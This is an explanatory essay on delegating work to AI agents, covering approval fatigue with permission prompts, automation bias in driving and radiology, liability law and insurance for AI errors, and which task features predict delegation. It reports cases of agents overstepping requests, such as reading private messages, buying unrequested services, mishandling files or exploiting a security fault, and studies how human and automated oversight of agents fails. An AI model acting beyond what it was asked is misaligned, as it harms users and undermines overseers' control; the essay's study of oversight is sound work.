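AI agents ask for permission far more often than diagnostic tools do, and people who answer dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them, a problem called *approval fatigue*. The largest experiment on it comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts, and reported a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

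The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%. If the testers had caught these at the same rate as the rest, they would have caught about 16. Some of the same commands seem to have been hard for both people and the check to recognise.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so programmers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of prompts, but most commands are harmless, so that rate alone is little evidence of how carefully users check them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, perhaps because they see a plan once, in plain language, while commands arrive constantly and in code.

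Fatigue can't explain every bad approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

| How people gave permission | Average prompts | Time spent on permissions | Unrequested actions blocked |
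|---|---|---|---|
| They approved every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| A model passed some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| They set their own rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

People who saw fewer prompts didn't catch more unrequested actions. Those who could write rules mostly chose "ask me" (114 of 140 rules) and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight. Fatigue probably doesn't explain much, because people spent only about two minutes of the roughly 11-minute study on permissions. A better explanation is that each request looked reasonable by itself, and few people compared it with the original task.

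Developers who carefully review an AI agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. This was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and the difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. The survey relies on developers' own reports and can't show why those who knew of incidents were less careful, but it gives little reason to expect that warnings alone would help.

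### Taking over at speed

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to predict her path. The employee behind the wheel, whose job was to take over if needed, was looking at a phone until about a second before the impact, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. An attentive driver would probably have had time to brake.

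Google had already seen the same problem. In 2013 it let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on freeways but needed supervision, and cameras showed some of them napping or putting on make-up at up to 56 miles per hour. The company, whose car division became Waymo, dropped that design and focused on cars that need no driver. One crash and one company trial are not enough to tell how often supervising drivers fail, but they fit what *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes among clinicians, who are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are multitasking, and at the end of a shift.

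### Bainbridge's irony

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why this problem gets worse as machines improve. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they understand and leave operators to watch the machine and deal with whatever it can't handle. Because operators no longer do the routine work, their skills fade and they lose track of what the machine is doing. When it fails, usually in a rare and difficult situation, they have to take over with less practice than they had before. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it by hand, but their successors would not. Radiologists who learn with AI from their first day could likewise lack experience of reading scans unaided.

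Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and make it stronger. An agent produces more reasoning, commands and text than a person can follow, so supervisors take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will do what its plan says. They add that companies may train models on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will produce more output of that kind, and mistakes will become harder to spot.

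There is less evidence that AI erodes skill than that people approve too much. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a worse understanding of the code. Most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the program without the agent. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and argues that AI harms skill when it replaces practice but may speed up learning when it adds to it. The experiment measured knowledge of one program and Yao studied people who were still learning, so neither shows that experts forget how to do the job after years of supervising. Bainbridge's account is plausible for agents, but researchers have had little time to test it.

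Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new ones, which suggests some adaptation, but it hasn't been enough to make approving individual commands work well.

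### Backstops that do work

Supervision can work well when the person reaches their own judgement before the machine influences it. Double reading of mammograms found more cancers than 1990s software did because the second reader examined the whole film. Two people watching the same machine are less useful. In flight simulators, crews accepted bad automated advice as readily as single pilots, according to *Check the box!*, though pilots did better when instructors had told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the advice.

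The order of steps also matters for a single reader. In experiments reported in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed fewer cancers overall when they searched the mammogram before seeing the computer's marks than when they saw the marks from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. But they missed more of the cancers that the computer had marked correctly (11% against 6%), so a programme with a very accurate tool might prefer to show the marks from the start.

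Handing control to a human works best when the machine can wait, as a robotaxi stopped on a quiet street usually can. A car that hands over control at 65 miles per hour travels nearly 100 feet in the next second. Anthropic's automated check also returns control to the user, who has to approve actions manually again if the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress.

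### What a backstop needs

A human backstop helps only if the person has enough time for each decision. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds per prompt when they approved everything, which is enough time to refuse a public post but not to understand a program. An organisation can give people more time for each decision by asking them to make fewer. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets agents work unattended on his own code but goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams.

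The person approving an AI's actions also needs to know what those actions will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Approving "python3 setup.py", for instance, allows whatever code is in that file to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts show whether the user could undo an action, so that people can focus on the actions they can't undo.

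Reviewers need practice to keep their skill, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI. This uses up some of the time the machine saves, so an employer under pressure will be tempted to drop it. A reviewer's authority is also easy to undermine. They may be free to refuse a change but still approve it because their boss has asked for twice as much output. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want the reviewer to be someone who gains nothing from approval and has no productivity target that discourages scrutiny. Simulator studies cited in *Check the box!* found that pilots resisted automation bias better when they were responsible for the overall result.

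The hardest condition to meet is that reviewers see errors regularly. If a machine gets one case in 1,000 wrong and a reviewer checks 100 cases a day, they will see a real error about once every ten working days. Airport security has the same problem with bombs, so it inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays of bags and rotates screeners off the machines. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' work in the same way, and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training.

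A company can also plant errors to measure how many its reviewer catches. At two a day, she would see 40 in four weeks. If she caught 30, her true catch rate would be about 75%, give or take 13 points. If she caught only six, the company would know that its approval step caught few errors, and it could redesign her job or stop counting her as a safeguard. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or she will learn to spot them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use the results to judge staff instead of improving the work.

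## Who pays when the machine is wrong?

An employer that learns how many errors its reviewers miss will probably act only if those errors cost it money. Whether they do depends on liability, which also affects whether a company lets AI act alone.

### Negligence, product liability and contract

Suppose a clinic uses software to read wrist X-rays without a radiologist. The software misses a violinist's fracture, the bone heals badly, and she loses $600,000 in earnings. She could try to recover the money from the clinic or from the company that made the software.

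*Negligence* law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The clinic might have been careless if it used the software outside its operating domain, and the maker if it tested the software at only one hospital. If both took reasonable care, the violinist bears the loss herself. Negligence law can also encourage clinics to use AI, because once most clinics rely on a good tool, a clinic that refuses to use it may be careless.

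*Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Under its strict form, the victim has to prove the defect but not carelessness. This rule is hard to apply to software. A program that misses one fracture in 100 may not be defective, since radiologists miss some too, and American courts have disagreed over whether software is a product. In cases about a product's design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which comes close to asking whether the maker was careless.

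The clinic and the maker can divide the loss in advance by *contract*. Software companies often limit what they owe a customer to about a year's fees. With that limit, if the clinic pays $20,000 a year and a court orders it to give the violinist $600,000, it can recover at most $20,000 from the maker. Under an *indemnity*, the maker instead promises to reimburse the clinic. The violinist signed neither agreement, so she can still sue the clinic or the maker.

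Negligence law tends to leave the loss with the operator or the victim, while strict product liability moves it to the maker. Contracts can shift the loss again, often to the company with less bargaining power.

### Who pays in medicine

American malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover AI that works without a doctor. According to Works in Progress, policies now often state that coverage "applies solely to interpretations reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician". Diagnostic errors already account for about a third of malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. If a hospital with such a policy let software report a scan on its own and the software missed a tumour, the hospital would have to pay for the error itself. Hospitals with these policies therefore need a radiologist to review and sign each scan to stay covered, even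 when the radiologist doesn't improve on the software's accuracy.

Digital Diagnostics, which makes the IDx-DR eye test, offers clinics an indemnity. If a clinic uses the device exactly as the FDA label prescribes, the company pays for damages caused by the software's mistakes, and it carries product liability insurance. A clinic that tests a patient whom the label excludes does so at its own risk, which gives clinics a reason to follow the label. Even with the indemnity, clinics have barely used IDx-DR.

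Doctronic says that its malpractice policy covers its AI system and holds the system to a doctor's legal standard (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*). Doctors were still approving every prescription renewal in August, so the policy could not have faced a claim by then over a renewal that no doctor had seen. In such a case, a court would have to decide whether a reasonable doctor would have renewed the drug without blood test results, which the system can't see.

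### Who pays on the road

When a Waymo car hits someone, there is no driver to blame. Waymo owns the car, chose the road and wrote the software, so the victim can pursue one company for either careless operation or a defective product. California has long required companies with driverless cars to show they could pay $5 million in claims. Because Waymo pays for crashes its cars cause, it gains directly from preventing them.

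Tesla's terms make the driver responsible, which has mostly protected the company, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *The Underlying Question for Insurance AI*. In 2023, juries sided with Tesla in two California cases over crashes involving Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensation for Tesla's share and another $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

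In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The cut would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

Tesla has since settled other cases before a jury could hear them. One concerned a fatal 2023 crash with Full Self-Driving engaged (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026), and another concerned a car on Autopilot that hit a parked fire truck (Lambert, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, 2026). The judge in the fire-truck case had already found the name "Autopilot" misleading and had let claims about Elon Musk's public statements go ahead (凤凰网, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*,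 2026). Terms that make the driver responsible protect a company less when its advertising encourages the driver to relax. They also can't bind a bystander, who never agreed to them.

Mercedes-Benz offered to accept responsibility for crashes that happened while its Drive Pilot system was driving a customer's car. The system, which went on sale in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada, drove by itself in slow motorway traffic. The driver could look away but had to take over within about ten seconds when asked, and Mercedes's offer applied only if the driver had met this duty. In the United States, the system cost $2,500 a year and worked only on approved freeways, in daylight, behind another car and at up to 40 miles per hour. In early 2026 Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class, reportedly because demand was weak and the technology expensive, and turned to a system that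 the driver has to supervise.

| System | Who pays for its errors | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | The maker, if the clinic follows the label | Very little use |
| Doctronic | The company's malpractice insurer | Doctors still approving every renewal in August |
| Waymo | Waymo | Nearly 4,500 cars, with no drivers |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | The driver, though juries may assign Tesla a share | About 1.1 million paying users at the end of 2025, who must supervise it |
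| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Mercedes, while the system drove | Left out of the newest S-Class |

In every case where the machine was meant to act unsupervised, a company had accepted the cost of its errors. Tesla could sell its software far more widely partly because it had not accepted that cost. But only Waymo has delegated a lot of work to the machine, so a clear answer about who pays looks necessary for delegation but not sufficient. A company that pays for errors also has a reason to restrict where its system works, and Drive Pilot's restrictions left it with little to offer customers.

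### How liability can slow AI down

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, warns that regulation, or even the prospect of it, could delay useful AI. He bases the claim that legal uncertainty has this effect on a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a liability scare.

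The scare began with jaw implants that contained Teflon and broke up inside patients. Their maker, Vitek, went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont won most of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending them. The Teflon in each implant was worth only a few cents. Large suppliers then stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from most such claims.

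A company that sells access to a general AI model could end up in DuPont's position. Suppose it earns $5,000 a year from a small medical customer and faces a one in 1,000 chance each year of a $10 million claim. Its expected loss is $10,000 a year, so it would do better to refuse the customer. The comparison is limited because patents measure invention, not use, and because DuPont earned almost nothing from implants, while a company that makes most of its money from medical AI can't leave the market so easily.

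In Gans's own model, delay has a different drawback: nobody learns whether the technology is harmful. Suppose an AI system brings benefits of $1 million a year, and there is a 60% chance that it also does $2 million of harm a year. Using it for one year loses $200,000 on average. But if that year reveals whether the system is harmful, society can keep it only if it is harmless, which makes the second year worth $400,000 on average. Trying the system is therefore worthwhile overall, as long as society can stop using it. If it can't, the second year loses another $200,000 on average.

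Liability could discourage such a trial, because the first company to use the system would pay for the harm while everybody else learned from it. This argument goes beyond Gans's model, in which a planner chooses how much AI to adopt and there are no lawsuits. But lawsuits also help people learn by revealing evidence of harm that companies would have kept to themselves.

### How clear liability can speed it up

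A hospital that doesn't know whether a software error would cost it nothing or $5 million has good reason to keep a doctor on every case. If the maker has agreed to pay for errors, or an insurer will cover them for a known premium, the hospital can compare the cost of using the software with the labour it saves. Liability also gives the maker a reason to invest in accuracy that customers can't observe.

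Some evidence supports this view too. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell after American states limited what healthcare providers owed for malpractice. A plausible reason is that doctors who face smaller claims have less reason to buy devices that prevent mistakes. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, who studied American manufacturers in the 1980s, found that moderate liability costs were associated with more new products and very high costs with fewer. Each theory could therefore be right at a different level of liability. None of these studies covers AI. The implant case also suggests that a sudden, unpredictable risk does more damage than a steady one.

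### Whether experts check the AI

One drawback of making the maker pay is that the person using the AI may stop checking it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this trade-off. In the model, an expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one that pays her more but may harm a client. She can consult an AI, whose advice is correct unless it hallucinates, in which case the advice is no better than a coin toss. She can also pay to check for a hallucination, but the check sometimes fails.

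Suppose an engineer would earn an extra $100,000 from a new design, but there is a 20% chance that it is unsound and would cost the client $1 million. Without advice, she should use the standard design, because the new one would lose $100,000 on average. She asks an AI that hallucinates 20% of the time. If it approves the new design, the chance that the design is unsound drops to about 2.7%, so the risk is worth taking.

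A check that catches 60% of hallucinations would find one behind about 8% of these approvals, and the engineer would then return to the standard design. This would save her an average of $100,000 each time if she is liable, so the check is worth about $8,000 to her. If the AI company is liable, finding a hallucination would make her lose the extra $100,000 without saving her any money, so she has no financial reason to check, although she may still do it to protect her reputation.

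Making the expert who uses an AI liable for its mistakes encourages her to check its output, but it gives the developer no reason to make the AI more accurate. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should be liable only when liability makes her check and checking is critical. Once the AI is accurate enough to use unchecked, the developer should be liable, so the best rule may change as AI improves.

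They also find that a more accurate AI can make matters worse, because experts may stop checking even when checking is still worthwhile. Making the developer liable can reduce the use of AI, because an expert who knows that she won't bother to check may worry about her reputation and avoid the AI.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable unless the expert failed to check. This would preserve both incentives. But a court would have to establish how carefully the expert had checked, and the only record might be a click on an "approve" button.

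The model is theoretical, and how well it applies depends largely on how many errors people catch when they check the machine's work. In the experiments on automation bias, people who were trying to find errors often missed them. When experts catch few errors, making them liable does little to improve safety, so the case for making the developer pay is stronger.

### When nobody charges for failures

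Firms may stop checking AI's work if neither the user nor the maker pays for its errors. Catalini and colleagues argue that it is rational for a firm to deploy AI without verifying its work when the firm keeps the gains and other people bear the failures. In the invoice example, a $3 check was worth paying for when an error cost the company more than $500. If the company had to cover only a tenth of each loss and its suppliers bore the rest, the check would be worth paying for only when the total loss exceeded $5,000. The company would check far fewer invoices, even though the machine was no more accurate.

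Competition adds to the pressure to stop checking AI's work, since a firm that keeps checking has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that charge firms for rare, severe failures. They also expect some companies to sell *liability as a service*, taking responsibility for an AI's results in return for a fee.

Liability deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay. It gives a start-up with $1 million in assets no more reason to prevent a $50 million loss than a $1 million one, because either would bankrupt it. One remedy is to make the manufacturer pay whatever the user can't, as in an older paper by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier that De Chiara and colleagues discuss. Another is to require insurance, as most countries do for drivers.

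### The law in Europe and America

Europe is about to place more of the loss on makers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies strict product liability to software, including AI systems, that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. Victims have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but several rules make this easier:

- If a company refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective.
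- If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or its link to the harm is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.
- The maker is liable for faulty updates, and for failing to provide updates needed for safety, as long as it controls the software.
- No contract can remove the maker's liability to the injured person.

Having a person check the machine doesn't protect its maker either. If a radiologist had also missed the violinist's fracture, the maker of defective software would still owe the violinist the full amount. A victim's own carelessness can reduce the amount, so a Tesla driver hurt while looking at a phone might receive less, but the driver's mistake wouldn't reduce a bystander's claim against Tesla.

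The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses or any losses suffered by companies. These exclusions matter a great deal for AI agents, most of which work on code, messages and money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts JPMorgan, which leaves customers with the losses their AI agents cause, with the Directive, which makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand pay for injuries but not for lost money. The new rules should therefore affect medicine and driving far more than banking or law.

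Makers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. Finland's draft law would remove it, according to the law firm Covington's online tracker (2025), current to August 2026. Covington listed only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted laws to implement the Directive. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, in *Neue Produkthaftung*).

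A hospital or bank that merely uses the software isn't liable under the Directive, so people harmed when it uses the software carelessly have to claim under national law. The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to make some of those claims easier but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

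American courts are still working out what AI companies owe to people who aren't their customers. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 ruling that let a job applicant argue that Workday, whose software screens applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. They also cite California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the state alleges that the company tested powerful models without adequate safeguards.

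### What insurers exclude and sell

Most general business policies were written before generative AI and don't mention it, so they may cover the harm it causes. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, now offers three optional exclusions for generative AI, described in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The broadest of the three removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. More insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but in July 2026 nobody knew how many would use them.

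Insurance Journal reports that the insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering company directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. Works in Progress, however, mentions the exclusion alongside malpractice insurance.

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). These policies usually require a security breach, but an agent can cause a loss without one. For example, an agent that a company has authorized to access its network and fix security faults might exploit one of them and expose customers' data, with no hacker involved.

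Errors shared by many customers are a bigger problem for insurers than isolated ones, because insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. If 10,000 customers each had a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year, an insurer would expect to pay about $10 million and would rarely pay more than $13 million. If all of them used the same AI model and it failed for all of them at once, the insurer could owe $1 billion. Some insurers are therefore discussing exclusions for failures of a single model that affect many organisations.

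Other companies, including Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell insurance against AI risks such as hallucinations and models that perform worse than promised. In November 2026 Cowbell launched a policy for small firms that covers AI agent losses that ordinary cyber and general policies leave out (Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This resembles the liability-as-a-service that Catalini and colleagues expect. Harbor would lose money whenever its checks failed, so it would have a stronger reason to check carefully than an employee who approves commands all day. But it has raised only $10 million, which one large loss could use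 up.

Insurers also have little claims history for setting premiums on agents. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own legal framework for agents, argue that strict liability would discourage companies from deploying agents if they couldn't manage or insure the risk. This seems right for small firms in particular, since a ten-person company usually can't absorb a $1 million mistake by an agent as a large bank can.

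## Which features predict where agents will be trusted next?

Insurers have too few claims to judge which uses of AI agents are risky, so the best guide to where companies will trust agents next is the work they have already handed to machines. The table scores 12 kinds of work on seven features. A score of 2 favours delegation, 0 counts against it, and 1 is in between. A job scores 2 in each column if:

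- Loss: an error usually does little harm.
- Undo: someone can easily reverse the error.
- Feedback: errors show within days.
- Checking: a person can tell in seconds whether a result is right.
- Hand-over: the machine can easily pass a doubtful case to a person.
- Liability: it is clear who pays for errors.
- Setting: the organisation controls the conditions.

| Work | Loss | Undo | Feedback | Checking | Hand-over | Liability | Setting | Total | Delegation by late 2026 |
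|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking card payments | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 13 | High |
| Writing code before release | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 13 | High |
| Routine customer service | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 | High |
| Removing social media posts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Renewing prescriptions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 | None yet |
| Writing clinical notes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | None officially |
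| Robotaxi rides | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Complete in mapped areas |
| Diabetic eye tests | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Allowed, little used |
| Court filings | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | None |
| Transfers by outside agents | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | None at the big banks |
| Mammograms with 1990s software | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | None, but wide adoption |
| Clearing normal mammograms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Allowed in Europe since September |

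The four highest totals all belong to work that companies mostly let software finish. Among the lower scorers, only robotaxis do much on their own. This somewhat supports the explanation, but the totals are rough. They weight every feature equally, and the scores are judgements made with the outcomes already known, which makes it easy to score work too highly where delegation has succeeded.

The four jobs that score 2 for loss are also the only ones that score 2 for undoing errors, so companies might care about only one of the two. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats reversibility and ease of verification as separate features of a task, which seems right in principle, but a dozen hand-picked cases can't show how much each feature matters.

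Fast feedback and clear liability look more promising, because all five widely delegated jobs score 2 on both and no other job does. But there are 98 possible rules that set a minimum score on one or two features, and 792 ways to choose five jobs from 12, so one of those rules could fit by luck up to one time in eight even if the scores meant nothing. The rule also fails for driverless trucks, which are not in the table. A crash would be noticed at once and the operator would clearly face the claim, yet driverless trucks carry very little freight.

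Companies seem less likely to delegate jobs in which an agent can easily hand a case to a person, since every job they have not widely delegated scores 2 on ease of handing over. In most of those jobs a person already does the work, so the agent can always hand a case back, but the employer also gains less by letting it act alone.

### Taxis and mammograms

Robotaxis score 0 for both loss and undoing errors, yet they are the most completely delegated work in the table. This mismatch arises partly because the table records how bad an error is but not how often it happens. Waymo's cars have an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles. Assuming seven miles per ride, including empty miles, that is one injury crash in more than 200,000 rides. Few other operators can show how rarely their systems do serious harm. Doctronic's sample, for example, is far too small to show how often a renewal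 would be dangerous.

Waymo also had a much stronger financial reason than a hospital to pay for the maps, testing and remote staff that made delegation possible, because it had no business unless it removed the driver.

The mammography software of the 1990s has nearly the lowest total, yet doctors used it on most American mammograms once Medicare paid for it. The doctors still read every film, so clinics could buy the software without trusting it. The features are therefore a poor guide to whether assistants will be adopted, which depends more on payment. Slow feedback, which can hold back a good tool, does help explain why this one lasted so long though it was of little use, since no clinic could tell from its own results that it wasn't helping.

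### Note-taking in clinics

An *AI scribe* records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts a note of the visit, which the doctor edits and signs. In surveys by Doximity, an online network for doctors, 29% of physicians used scribes or similar voice tools in January 2026, up from 20% in April 2025. Among American doctors, 81% used AI of any kind in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. In the largest published roll-out, scribes assisted with more than 300,000 visits in ten weeks, according to *Transforming Cardiology with AI*.

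AI-drafted clinical notes often contain errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 doctors in California rated 356 draft notes on their own visits in 2024. The software left something out of 18% of the drafts and made something up in 11.5%. In 5.3%, the doctor found an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. The doctors were volunteers judging notes on their own visits, so they may have overlooked some omissions.

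A newer test still found many errors, although products have presumably improved since 2024. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient. Two AI models from different companies then tried to refute every suspected error. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two of the products described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. Doctors who checked samples of the findings upheld 32 of 33.

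When Fox and colleagues changed only the AI reviewer and the standard it applied, the share of faulty notes in their sample ranged from 28% to 97%. Error rates from different studies are therefore little help in judging which product is better. Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe company's study that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' own notes. In a comparison of 11 products with 18 human note-takers, the AI notes scored lower on every measure.

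The benefits of AI scribes are less certain than their rapid adoption suggests. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarises a trial by Lukac and colleagues that compared two scribes with ordinary note-taking. The scribes improved some measures of burnout but had mixed effects on documentation time. A cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* had cut documentation time by about 30% at its first evaluation, though its software once mistranscribed the drug name pantoprazole as the Dutch for "plant care".

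AI scribes spread quickly despite their errors, mainly because the doctor can review a draft in a minute or two and remains responsible for it. They have also generally reached American clinics without needing FDA authorisation. Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe as long as someone checked each note before submitting it.

Doctors may not always check a draft before signing it. In Taylor and colleagues' study, doctors changed 9% of the words in the typical draft and left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. If the unedited notes were as likely as the others to contain a serious error, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have entered the record with one. That estimate may be too high, because two thirds of the rated drafts had nothing wrong with them and doctors have no reason to edit a draft they find no fault in. But it also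 leaves out errors that doctors missed in the notes they edited. A tired doctor could easily start signing notes without reading them, and the clinic would then have delegated its notes without anyone deciding to.

### What usage data say about the rival explanations

If these features predict where agents spread, most agent work should be in fields where errors do little harm and are found quickly. Software fits this prediction. It accounts for about half of agent actions on Anthropic's platform but employs only about 4% of American workers. Cosmic, a software company, lists the next largest fields in the same data as back-office automation (9.1%), marketing (4.4%), sales (4.3%) and finance (4.0%). Finance fits the prediction poorly, because its share is almost the same as marketing's although its errors usually do more harm. But an agent that checks a ledger counts towards finance as much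 as one that moves money, so the figures don't show how risky the work was.

*The Delegation Divide* (2026) had AI models rate 18,796 job tasks across occupations by how much of each an agent could do. The models judged that agents could do substantial parts of half the tasks but could finish only 2.4% without a person. The tasks agents could finish alone were mostly clerical, such as proofreading, typing and data entry. The paper used the lower rating when the models disagreed, so 2.4% is a cautious figure. The ratings cover only what agents could do, and a task can be easy to delegate for years before anyone delegates it.

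*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) comes closer to measuring actual use. It compares about 888,000 instruction files that people wrote for agents and published on GitHub with a list of nearly 18,000 job tasks. Better-paid occupations matched the files more closely among those that need a bachelor's degree or less, but less closely among those that need a master's degree or more. The features would predict this second pattern, because doctors and lawyers make high-stakes decisions that are hard to check. Licensing rules could also explain it, or expert work may be hard to write down in advance. The sample may also miss agent use by people such as surgeons, who have little reason to post files on a site for programmers.

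In a survey of 43 health systems reported by Becker's Hospital Review, 77% named immature tools as a barrier to AI, 47% named finances and 40% named uncertainty about regulation. Immature tools were therefore a more common complaint than finances or regulation, at least among the people who choose the tools.

Old computer systems also hold agents back, partly by making their work harder to check. Of the 12 companies interviewed by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues, seven used AI in live work only as an assistant, and four had experiments that went further than their live use. One of these four, which works under safety rules, had built agents that assess how dangerous a malfunction would be, but it couldn't use them for safety work because it couldn't document the limits of their behaviour. An automatic check of an agent's output needs the same scattered documents as the agent does, so a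 company that can't give an agent the right information usually can't check its work easily either.

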